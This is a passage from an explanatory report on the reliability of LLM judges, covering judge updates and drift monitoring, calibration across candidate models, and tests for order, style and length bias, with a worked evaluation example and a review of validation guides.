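The appendix does not resolve this conflict. The researchers fixed a rule in advance and applied it to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, but it tested only for separation and for anchors crossing the threshold. It omitted the ranking question, so those checks provide no evidence about the audit as published.

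Other results in the appendix suggest that Qwen's ranking change was real but modest. Its top-30% selection changed by 12 percentage points more than repeat noise would explain, compared with 35 for Gemma and 9 for GPT. Two measurements of each proposal's shift correlated at 0.81 for Gemma but only 0.25 for Qwen, so most of the variation in Qwen's shifts between proposals was noise. Even so, Qwen's change was more than a constant offset. When a language model compared Qwen's paired explanations for proposals whose score moved by at least a point, it judged that only 46% of the pairs gave the same assessment.

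With enough items, almost any new version of a judge will show some ranking change beyond noise, so a change needs to exceed a minimum size before it counts. An evaluator could decide in advance how much extra change in the selection is acceptable. With a limit of 15 points, Gemma would need rescoring, while Qwen and GPT would not. The right limit depends on how the scores are used. A modest ranking change may hardly affect the average score of a large evaluation, but it can matter a great deal when the judge selects individual answers.

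### Upgrades without a clear gain in accuracy

A newer or larger judge is not always more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They compared each model with the next in its series on LLMBar and two sets of human preferences, which gave 18 comparisons.

After correction for the number of comparisons, only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B significantly improved accuracy, which rose from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar and by less on votes from Chatbot Arena. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points, and none of those changes was significant even before the correction. On PandaLM, the third test set, Qwen3 32B scored 76.9%, slightly below the 1.7B model's 77.9%.

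These tests could have missed small gains, since 2.2 points on LLMBar's 419 pairs is only about nine pairs. Two judges with similar accuracy can also give different verdicts. If each is right on 80 of 100 pairs, they could disagree on as many as 40. An upgrade with no measurable gain in accuracy could therefore still change which candidate wins, and it may not remove an existing bias. MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers were swapped, the highest rate among the four releases (the lowest was 11.7%).

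### Monitoring for unannounced changes

An audit works when the evaluator knows that a change is coming. If a company updates a hosted model without notice, the evaluator may see only that a product's average score has fallen, without knowing whether the product got worse or the judge changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by mixing anchors, which are old, fixed answers with human labels, into the stream of new items. A worse product cannot affect the anchors' scores, so a lasting change in those scores must come from the judge.

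A conventional test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm if the evaluator runs it once, but that chance grows if the evaluator runs it again after every new score. When Li did this with a test on the most recent anchor scores, it gave a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams from one dataset and 67% from another, although nothing had changed.

An e-process avoids this problem. It is a running measure of the evidence that the judge has changed. It starts at 1 and never falls below zero, and if the judge hasn't changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the evaluator decides to stop. It works like the balance of a gambler who bets on a change. If the judge is the same, the bets are fair and the balance doesn't tend to grow.

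If nothing has changed, the chance that the balance ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α* (Ville's inequality). With *α* = 0.1, the alarm threshold is 10. The evaluator can check after every score, for as long as monitoring runs, and the total chance of a false alarm is still at most 10%.

To apply this to a judge, Li puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates a gap for each anchor:

*g* = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

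Let *q* be the average gap before monitoring begins. To look for rising scores, each new anchor multiplies the balance by

1 + *λ*(*g* − *q*)

where *λ* is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier anchors. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and the judge begins to score every anchor 0.2 higher. Then *g* is 0.6, and with *λ* = 1 each anchor multiplies the balance by 1.1. After 25 anchors the balance is 10.8, and the alarm goes off. Real scores vary, so detection usually takes longer.

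A second e-process with the opposite sign tests for falling scores. HelpSteer2, one of the datasets, contains chatbot answers that people rated on five qualities, so it needs ten e-processes, two for each quality. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 10%, the threshold rises from 10 to 100. The e-process for the judge in the example would reach 100 after 49 anchors.

### How well the monitor worked

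Li staged an unannounced update by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through streams of 1,200 items. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on average on any quality. The table shows how many of 60 simulated runs detected the change, on HelpSteer2 and on TL;DR, a collection of rated summaries:

| Anchor set | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 anchors, one scored every 20 items | 4 | 4 |
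| 150 anchors, one scored every 8 items | 37 | 23 |
| 200 anchors, one scored every 5 items | 60 | 50 |

A small anchor set therefore gives little protection against a subtle change. Even with 200 anchors, the typical delay was about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. Another table in the paper gives a detection rate of 97% for HelpSteer2 (58 of 60 runs), apparently because the other two alarms came before the change.

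To check whether a fall in scores comes from the product, Li runs separate e-processes on the product's scores. If the anchors also trigger an alarm no later than 300 items after the product alarm, Li attributes the change to the judge. In a harder test, a stricter prompt lowered the judge's scores and made the product look worse. The rule correctly identified the judge in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and all 120 on TL;DR. In half of those runs the product had also become worse, but the rule identifies only the judge as the cause, so the product needs another check once the judge is working properly again.

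The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the baseline *q* is exact. It was exact in these simulations because they reused stored scores. A live judge has repeat noise, so an average from one pass over the anchors is only an estimate. The e-process would eventually build up evidence from even a small baseline error. Scoring the anchors several times at the start reduces this error, and a small tolerance around the baseline would allow for the rest.

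The monitor also tracks only the average gap. In the example with five proposals, the ranking changed while the mean stayed at 6, so the monitor would not have detected the change. A separate e-process on the absolute size of each gap could detect it. With the update to Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, the average shifts were small, but on the five HelpSteer2 qualities the new judge gave exactly the same score as the old one on only 63% to 83% of items.

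### When the answers change and the judge does not

A judge can also become less accurate when the material it judges changes. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (*PromptOps*, 2026) tested this with conversations between customers and shopping chatbots. People had rated the conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each test stream had 500 turns, and the mix of high and low ratings changed abruptly after turn 214.

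The researchers compared a fixed judging prompt with prompts that a program rewrote several times using recent human ratings. One method rewrote only the scoring rubric for a judge based on GPT-5.4-nano. On one type of stream, its average error before the change was 0.37 points, 58% below the fixed prompt's. Its error rose to 0.66 just after the change, 12% above the fixed prompt's, then fell to 0.52 by the end, 25% below the fixed prompt's.

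All 12 combinations of judge and rewriting method lost some of their advantage over the fixed prompt just after the change. By the end they all did better than the fixed prompt again, but ten led by less than they had before the change. The rewritten prompts may have become too specialised to the earlier conversations, although the experiment did not establish the cause.

Rewriting the rubric as soon as errors rose in the latest 20 turns reduced this method's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47. But detecting the rise required an immediate human rating for every turn, which few real systems have. The evidence is also limited to one benchmark, with only three streams of each type.

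Fixed anchors cannot reveal this kind of problem, because an unchanged judge will keep giving them the same scores. The evaluator needs human labels for recent answers. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix collects such labels for a judge that checks short texts telling viewers why they might like a title. Each week, people label about 300 of these texts, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three people rate each text, and the majority decides the correct label.

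The judge triggers an alert if its performance falls more than two standard deviations below that of the average rater. Suppose three raters match the majority label on 90%, 84% and 93% of the texts. Their mean is 89% and their standard deviation is 4.6 points, so the judge must reach about 80%. If the raters instead match it on 95%, 85% and 75%, the minimum drops to 65%. Basing the minimum on the raters' scores allows for weeks with difficult texts, but it can also let a poor judge pass when those scores vary widely. With only three raters, the standard deviation is a rough estimate.

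The team plans to respond to an alert by revising the rubric, having a person review it, and keeping the old version in case the new one performs worse. It has not yet tried this on the live service because no alert occurred during a five-week test. The weekly reviews found problems that the agreement figures had missed, such as texts that sometimes compared two stand-up specials with shared tags but very different cultural contexts. When a problem keeps recurring, experts rewrite the guidelines for both the raters and the judge. Older labels then reflect the old guidelines, so a change in agreement may come from the new guidelines rather than from the judge.

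### One calibration for several candidate models

A new candidate model is also a change, because the judge may grade its answers more or less accurately than those of earlier models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can reverse a comparison. The analysis uses a standard correction for a judge that marks answers right or wrong:

estimated accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

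Sensitivity is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Both come from a sample with human labels. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often.

Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly and model B 65%. The judge rejects 80% of the wrong answers from both, but it accepts 80% of A's correct answers and only 70% of B's. Overall, it therefore accepts 56% of A's answers and 52.5% of B's. With separate calibrations, the formula gives the true accuracies. If the evaluator uses A's calibration for both, B's estimate becomes (0.525 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 54.2%, and B appears less accurate than A.

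Fiedler found differences of this kind in answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* on biology questions was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. On maths questions it was 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could have been due to chance. In one of the two subjects, using the same calibration for both models gave a clearly negative difference between them, although the true difference was positive.

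The danger is greatest when *J* is small, because the formula divides by it. At *J* = 0.09, a 2-point error in the share accepted becomes an error of about 22 points in the estimated accuracy. An evaluator should therefore calculate *J* separately for each candidate and not share a calibration between candidates whose values clearly differ. Similar values make sharing more reasonable but do not prove it safe, especially when the candidates are close.

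### When old and new scores are comparable

Scores from different dates are comparable without adjustment if the judge has not changed and fresh human labels show that it grades current answers as accurately as before. If the judge has changed, the safest method is to rescore the old answers with the new judge and compare only the new scores. The new judge must first pass the same kinds of checks, including the order and style tests. This method works however the judge's rankings have changed, but the evaluator must have saved the old answers, the questions and any references.

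If rescoring every answer is impractical, both versions of the judge can score the same sample of answers. Suppose the old judge gave model X an average of 6.4, and the new judge gives model Y an average of 6.9. On a sample of 100 answers, the new judge scores 0.4 points higher on average than the old one, with a standard error of 0.1. The adjusted difference between the models is 0.5 − 0.4, or 0.1.

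That difference is also less certain than either average. If each average comes from 300 answers with a standard deviation of 1.5, its standard error is about 0.09. Combining these two errors with the shared sample's error of 0.1 gives the difference a standard error of √(0.09² + 0.09² + 0.1²), or about 0.16. The data therefore provide no good evidence that Y is better than X. The adjustment assumes that the shift is the same for both models' answers, so the shared sample should include answers from both.

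An adjustment like this works for averages when the scale has shifted but the ranking has changed little. It is much less reliable for individual decisions, as the remaining 19.1% disagreement in the GPT test shows. An evaluator should not combine old and new scores in one ranked list unless the new judge has rescored the old items.

A new rubric may change what the scores measure. If the old rubric rewarded detail and the new one rewards only correctness, the old scores can't be converted into correctness scores. The evaluator should start a new series and rescore any earlier answers that belong in it. For a hosted judge, the evaluator has to score the shared sample with the old version before the company withdraws it.

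## Running the controls together in one evaluation

In an invented example, a company is choosing between two models, X and Y, to answer its customers' technical questions. Both models answer the same 500 prompts, and a judge compares their answers.

### Before the first judge call

The evaluator first writes down what makes one answer better than another. Here, the better answer solves the customer's problem more correctly and completely. Format and length are nuisance variables unless the customer asked for a specific format or length. The prompts are a random sample of real questions, with at most one from each customer.

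Next, the evaluator fixes the judge and records its dated model version, prompt, settings and parser. Each call contains a single pair of answers, because verdicts can influence each other when a judge gives several in one context. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals in one context, and repeated this 200 times in random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came straight after an acceptance. The other two judges had the same tendency. When verdicts are batched like this, the unit of analysis is the whole batch.

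Li and Ding also show that average acceptance rates can mislead when an evaluator compares two groups. Suppose quality is measured in log-odds of acceptance, and one group has proposals of quality 3 and −1 while the other has two of quality 0.8. The first group has the higher average quality (1 against 0.8) but the lower acceptance rate (61% against 69%). More calls to the judge would only make those two rates more precise. Whether this is an error depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. The company wants to know how often X gives the better answer, so a win rate is the right measure.

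Of the 500 prompts, 200 have a definite answer. Product specialists write references for these without seeing the answers from X or Y. The other 300 prompts have no reference.

### A budget of 2,000 calls

| Purpose | Items | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of X and Y | 500 prompts, both orders | 1,000 |
| Style-only edits | 100 pairs, both orders | 200 |
| Length | 80 padding pairs and 20 truncation pairs, both orders | 200 |
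| Repeats | 100 of the 500 prompts, twice more in each order | 400 |
| Anchors | 100 pairs with human labels, both orders | 200 |
| Total | | 2,000 |

The controls double the cost of a comparison that already uses both orders. At $12 per 1,000 judgments, roughly the price of GPT-6 Astra in the JEV study, the judgments cost $24 in total. The human labels and references will usually cost far more.

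The anchors are pairs from earlier customer questions. In 30 of them, the wrong answer copies the reference's wording, as in the Venus example.

The padding pairs need extra text that sounds useful. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) padded some answers with clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer version in every pair of equal quality, although it penalised obvious filler. A test that used only obvious filler would have missed this preference.

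### The prompt is the unit

The evaluator averages the verdicts from both orders, so X scores 1, ½ or 0 on each prompt. Its win rate is the average of these 500 scores, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × standard deviation of the scores / √500

The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.5, so the margin is at most 4.4 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 verdicts as independent would replace √500 with √1,000 and give 3.1 points, which is too small because two verdicts on the same pair of answers usually agree. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers clustered standard errors for this reason.

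Related prompts cause the same problem. If the 500 prompts were 100 questions in five near-identical wordings each, the margin could be as large as 9.8 points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for such clusters. The formula adds the covariance between results in the same cluster to the usual variance.

If the judge scored each answer separately, the evaluator would also need a paired analysis, subtracting Y's score from X's on each prompt and calculating the standard error from the 500 differences. If each model's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the correlation between them was 0.5, the standard error would be 0.067, compared with 0.095 if the evaluator ignored the pairing.

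Before running the comparison, the evaluator should also work out the smallest difference that the comparison can reliably detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this the minimum detectable effect. For an 80% chance of detection, it is about 2.8 standard errors, or at most 6.3 points here. The comparison would therefore probably detect a true win rate of about 56%, but could easily miss one of 53%.

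### How many test pairs a bias test needs

A bias matters if it is large enough to turn a loss into a win. How far it can move the win rate depends on how often the two models differ in the feature the judge favours:

shift in win rate = ½ × signed preference × net share

The signed preference comes from style or padding pairs. The net share is the share of prompts on which only X's answer has the feature, minus the share on which only Y's does. If X alone uses markdown on 150 of 500 prompts and Y alone on 50, the net share is 20%. The evaluator can calculate the net share without knowing which model won.

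The formula probably overstates the shift, because a preference measured on equally good answers has less influence when one answer is clearly better. This makes it a cautious basis for planning. The table shows how strong a preference would have to be to produce a 56% win rate for two equally good models, and how many test pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting it:

| Net share | Signed preference | Test pairs needed |
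|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12 | 545 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 196 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 87 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 22 |

These numbers come from (2.8 / signed preference)², which assumes the largest possible variation between pairs. The 100 style pairs in the budget can detect a preference of 0.28, so they are enough at a net share of 20% but would not be if X always used markdown and Y never did.

The evaluator sets the acceptance limits before seeing the comparison, so that they aren't tempted to accept a doubtful judge because it chose the expected winner. In this example, format and length may each shift the win rate by at most 3 points. This is half of the 6-point lead, because the two shifts could add up. The limit applies to the unfavourable end of the 95% interval, because a small test can miss a large bias.

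### Why the controls must be crossed

To cross two controls is to test every combination of them. Suppose an evaluator tests the judge on 100 pairs with equal content, always with the markdown version in slot A, and the judge chooses slot A 80 times. This could be a preference for markdown or for the first slot. Judging the same pairs with markdown in slot B shows which:

| Judge | Slot A wins, markdown in A | Slot A wins, markdown in B | Slot A overall | Markdown overall |
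|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers markdown | 80 | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| Prefers the first slot | 80 | 80 | 80% | 50% |
| Has both preferences | 80 | 50 | 65% | 65% |

All three judges look identical in the first column. The same confusion would arise in the main comparison if X usually wrote in markdown and always came first.

A judge could also favor the letter "A" wherever it appears. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* checks for label effects by showing the same pair once with the labels A and B and once with 1 and 2. Averaging over both orders removes a fixed preference for a label as well as for a slot, as long as each slot keeps its label when the answers are swapped.

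Comparing the models' original answers in both orders does not reveal a style preference. In Xu, Zeng and colleagues' model,

log-odds that the first answer wins = (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) + *c*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *κ*

where *θ* is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 for markdown and 0 for prose, *c* is the preference for markdown and *κ* is the preference for the first slot. If *c* falls by 0.5 and the quality of every markdown answer rises by 0.5, all the predictions stay the same. The data therefore cannot determine *c*, although they can determine *κ* because the order changes within each pair. In 48 sets of real verdicts, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about *c*. Writing the same content in two styles solved the problem, because both versions then had the same *θ*. The style regression on Chatbot Arena gets around it differently, by assuming that each model has one strength for all its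 answers.

Biases can also interact. A judge's preference for padded answers might be 0.10 in prose and 0.40 in markdown, so a test that used only prose would miss the larger figure. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in language models, acknowledges that its main test cannot detect interactions because it changes one factor at a time. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which rotates evaluations among several judges, cancels only each judge's average leniency. If one judge is lenient on reasoning and strict on creative writing, that difference remains as noise.

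The evaluator can test for an interaction between format and length with 400 calls, the number budgeted for the separate style and length tests. The test needs four versions of each of 50 answers: short prose, long prose, short markdown and long markdown. Comparing prose with markdown at each length, and short with long in each format, takes four comparisons per answer, each run in both orders. With only 50 answers, the test would detect only large interactions. Truncation pairs would need extra calls.

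### When a remedy changes another bias

Soumik measured how remedies for one bias affected other biases. The combined remedy in this table added step-by-step reasoning, a rubric and an order swap to the bare prompt. Positive values mean a preference for markdown or the longer answer.

| Judge | Markdown: bare | Markdown: combined | Length: bare | Length: combined | Truncation pairs correct: bare | Truncation pairs correct: combined |
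|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +0.73 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.74 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.35 | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% | 100% |

With the combined remedy, Claude agreed more often with human labels on MT-Bench, but its measured preferences for markdown and length also rose. Reasoning alone lowered its markdown preference and raised its length preference by about the same amount. With only 50 questions, changes of this size could be due to chance, and the length scores include the 16 pairs in which the padding had failed.

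The first version of Soumik's paper reported that order swaps reduced style bias by 0.12 on average and increased verbosity bias by 0.07. The revision found smaller and less consistent effects, and no remedy that reduced the length preference for every judge. The earlier result was partly due to the test design, which always put the markdown answer in slot A. The style score therefore included any slot preference, which the swap removed. The length pairs still have no copies with the slots reversed, so the effect of swaps on length, up to 0.16 in the revision, could have the same cause.

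After applying any remedy, the evaluator should therefore repeat all the bias tests, including those the judge had already passed.

### What to do when a control fails

The limits in this table suit the invented example. Another evaluation would need its own.

| Check | Limit | Action if the judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable replies | At most 1% | **Change the prompt** to ask for a simpler final line, or raise the output limit |
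| Slot preference | No limit if both orders are averaged | **Correct** by averaging |
| Disagreement between same-order repeats | At most 15% | **Correct** by averaging more calls, or **replace the judge** if this costs too much |
| Markdown preference | At most 3 points of win rate | **Correct** by stripping the formatting |
| Padding preference | At most 3 points of win rate | **Correct** by subtracting the measured effect, or **replace the judge** if the effect varies between tasks |
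| Truncation pairs | At least 18 of 20 right | **Replace the judge** |
| Anchors whose wrong answer copies the reference's wording | At least 27 of 30 right | **Change the prompt** to explain how to use the reference |
| All anchors | At least 80 of 100 right | **Replace the judge**, or **use people** if no other judge passes |
| Agreement between the people who labelled the anchors | At least 80% | **Use people**: clarify the definition of quality and have a larger panel label the anchors again |

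A correction works when the judge can recognise quality but adds a measurable bias. If the judge cannot tell a complete answer from a truncated one, no calculation can recover that difference from its verdicts.

Correcting a bias that isn't there can do harm. Xu, Zeng and colleagues simulated an unbiased judge and used its verdicts to pick the five best of 30 answers. With their correction, the share of the best answers that were picked fell from 86% to 79%. They suggest applying a correction only if it improves agreement on trusted anchors. With at least ten anchors, this rule led to no harmful corrections in 6,000 test decisions, though they estimate that the true rate could be as high as 6%.

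In the company's evaluation, the judge chooses markdown in both orders on 50 of the 100 style pairs, chooses prose in both orders on 30, and gives conflicting verdicts on 20. Its signed preference is +0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.37. At a net share of 20%, a preference at the upper end of that interval could shift the win rate by 3.7 points, which exceeds the limit. The evaluator strips the formatting and uses another 200 calls to compare stripped answers with prose versions on 100 new pairs. The signed preference is now +0.02 and the largest plausible shift is 2.0 points, so the judge passes this check, and it passes all the others.

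### The comparison and its analysis

The judge now compares X and Y on all 500 prompts, and the evaluator checks the order effects before looking at the winner. The verdicts from the two orders conflict on 80 prompts, a flip rate of 16%. The judge chose the first slot both times in 52 of these conflicts and the second slot both times in 28. It therefore leans towards the first slot, but averaging over the two orders cancels this bias. When the judge repeats a comparison in the same order, its verdicts disagree 11% of the time, so repeat noise accounts for about two thirds of the flips.

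X wins in both orders on 240 prompts and Y on 180, so X's win rate is (240 + 40) / 500, or 56.0%. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.454, and the margin is 4.0 points. The cluster formula gives the same result if each prompt counts as a cluster of two verdicts. X's true win rate is plausibly between 52.0% and 60.0%, so the company has reasonable evidence that X is better.

The style test affects how firm this conclusion is. If the evaluator had left the formatting in and still measured 56.0%, the estimated effect of markdown would have been 2 points. Subtracting that effect and allowing for its uncertainty would give 54.0%, with an interval from 49.7% to 58.3%, which includes 50% and so would not establish that X is better.

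### Two guides to validation and reporting

Norman and colleagues propose a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol":

1. Report Cohen's kappa or a similar measure alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Judge pairs in both orders and report the distance between one half and the share of verdicts for slot A.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, with caching off.
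4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These steps would catch a judge such as Qwen 3 8B, which repeats a strong position preference on every run. But the fifth step can miss a judge that is sensitive to answer order without favouring one position. GPT-4o-mini passes that step, with a reliability of 0.959 and a position bias of 0.047 on MT-Bench, yet 38.0% of its verdicts on JudgeBench changed when the answer order changed. Reporting the flip rate and the direction of the flips would reveal this sensitivity.

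The protocol has no tests for style, length or references, and does not specify how many items to use or what to do if a judge fails. It also relies on public benchmarks, which may not resemble the evaluator's own prompts. The company's anchors and style pairs address that weakness.

*LLJ Cards* covers the documentation that Norman and colleagues leave out. Chehbouni and colleagues divide its 45 questions among five cards: context, evaluation criteria, pipeline, evaluation and prototyping. On the prototyping card, the evaluator records which models and prompts they tried, whether the test set included hard cases, and when tuning stopped. Other cards cover how the final score was calculated, what harm a wrong result could cause, and how the evaluator will maintain a judge that stays in use.

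The cards include questions about whether the evaluator tested validity and reliability, but they do not specify tests, sample sizes or limits. They mention position checks only as an example of what users already do informally. An evaluator could answer all 45 questions without ever having swapped the order of the answers. Chehbouni and colleagues derived the cards from a literature review and do not report testing whether the cards improve evaluations.

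The two guides are therefore best used together. The company's report should state the definition of quality, the full judge configuration, the source of the references, every prompt it tried and the limits it set in advance. It should give the win rate with its interval, the counts of 240, 180 and 80, and how the conflicts split between the slots. It should also disclose that the judge failed the first markdown test and how the evaluator responded.

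### A disclosed gap in an ARC-AGI-2 system

When a paper discloses a missing control, readers can work out how its absence might affect the results. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles whose solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that generates up to 29 candidate solutions per puzzle. Three GPT-5.2 judges each read all the candidates and their reasoning in a single prompt and choose the two most likely to be right. In February 2026, the system scored 72.9% on the benchmark's semi-private set, then the highest verified score.

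Land reports that all three judges saw the candidates in the same fixed order, and that the system did not correct for position, length or format. Agreement among the judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a preference for early candidates would affect all three. If the candidates were also ordered by the method that produced them, a preference for code could be mistaken for a preference for a position.

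The fixed order doesn't invalidate the 72.9%, because the benchmark checks the final grids against known solutions. A position preference might have steered the judges towards right or wrong candidates, but it could not make a wrong grid count as right. On the public puzzles, the judges' selections got seven more of the 167 test grids right than a majority vote would have, and shuffling might raise or lower that gain. Land suggests improving the system by giving each judge a different order, which would need no extra calls. If the judges' verdicts had been the score, as in the company's comparison, the fixed order would have cast doubt on the result.

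### What to run again next time

Later evaluations can reuse much of this work if the evaluator saves the answers, references, test pairs, human labels and raw judge replies.

| Change | Run again | Calls | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model, Z, challenges X | Comparison and repeats, with human labels for some of Z's answers | 1,400 | References, and the style and length results if Z's answers are similar in kind |
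| The judge's model, prompt or settings | Everything | 2,000 | All texts and human labels |
| A new type of prompt | Everything, with new references, test pairs and anchors | 2,000 | The procedure |
| Corrections to 20 reference answers | Those 20 prompts in both orders | 40 | All other verdicts |
| The parser | Nothing, but recalculate every result | 0 | The saved raw replies |
| Time passes with a hosted judge | Anchors | 200 | Everything, if the anchor results have not changed |

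The anchors mainly measure accuracy, so a hosted judge's bias toward markdown could grow without visibly changing its anchor results. Adding 20 of the earlier style pairs to the routine check would take 40 more calls. These pairs would reveal only a large change, but the evaluator could use them to decide when to repeat the full style test.
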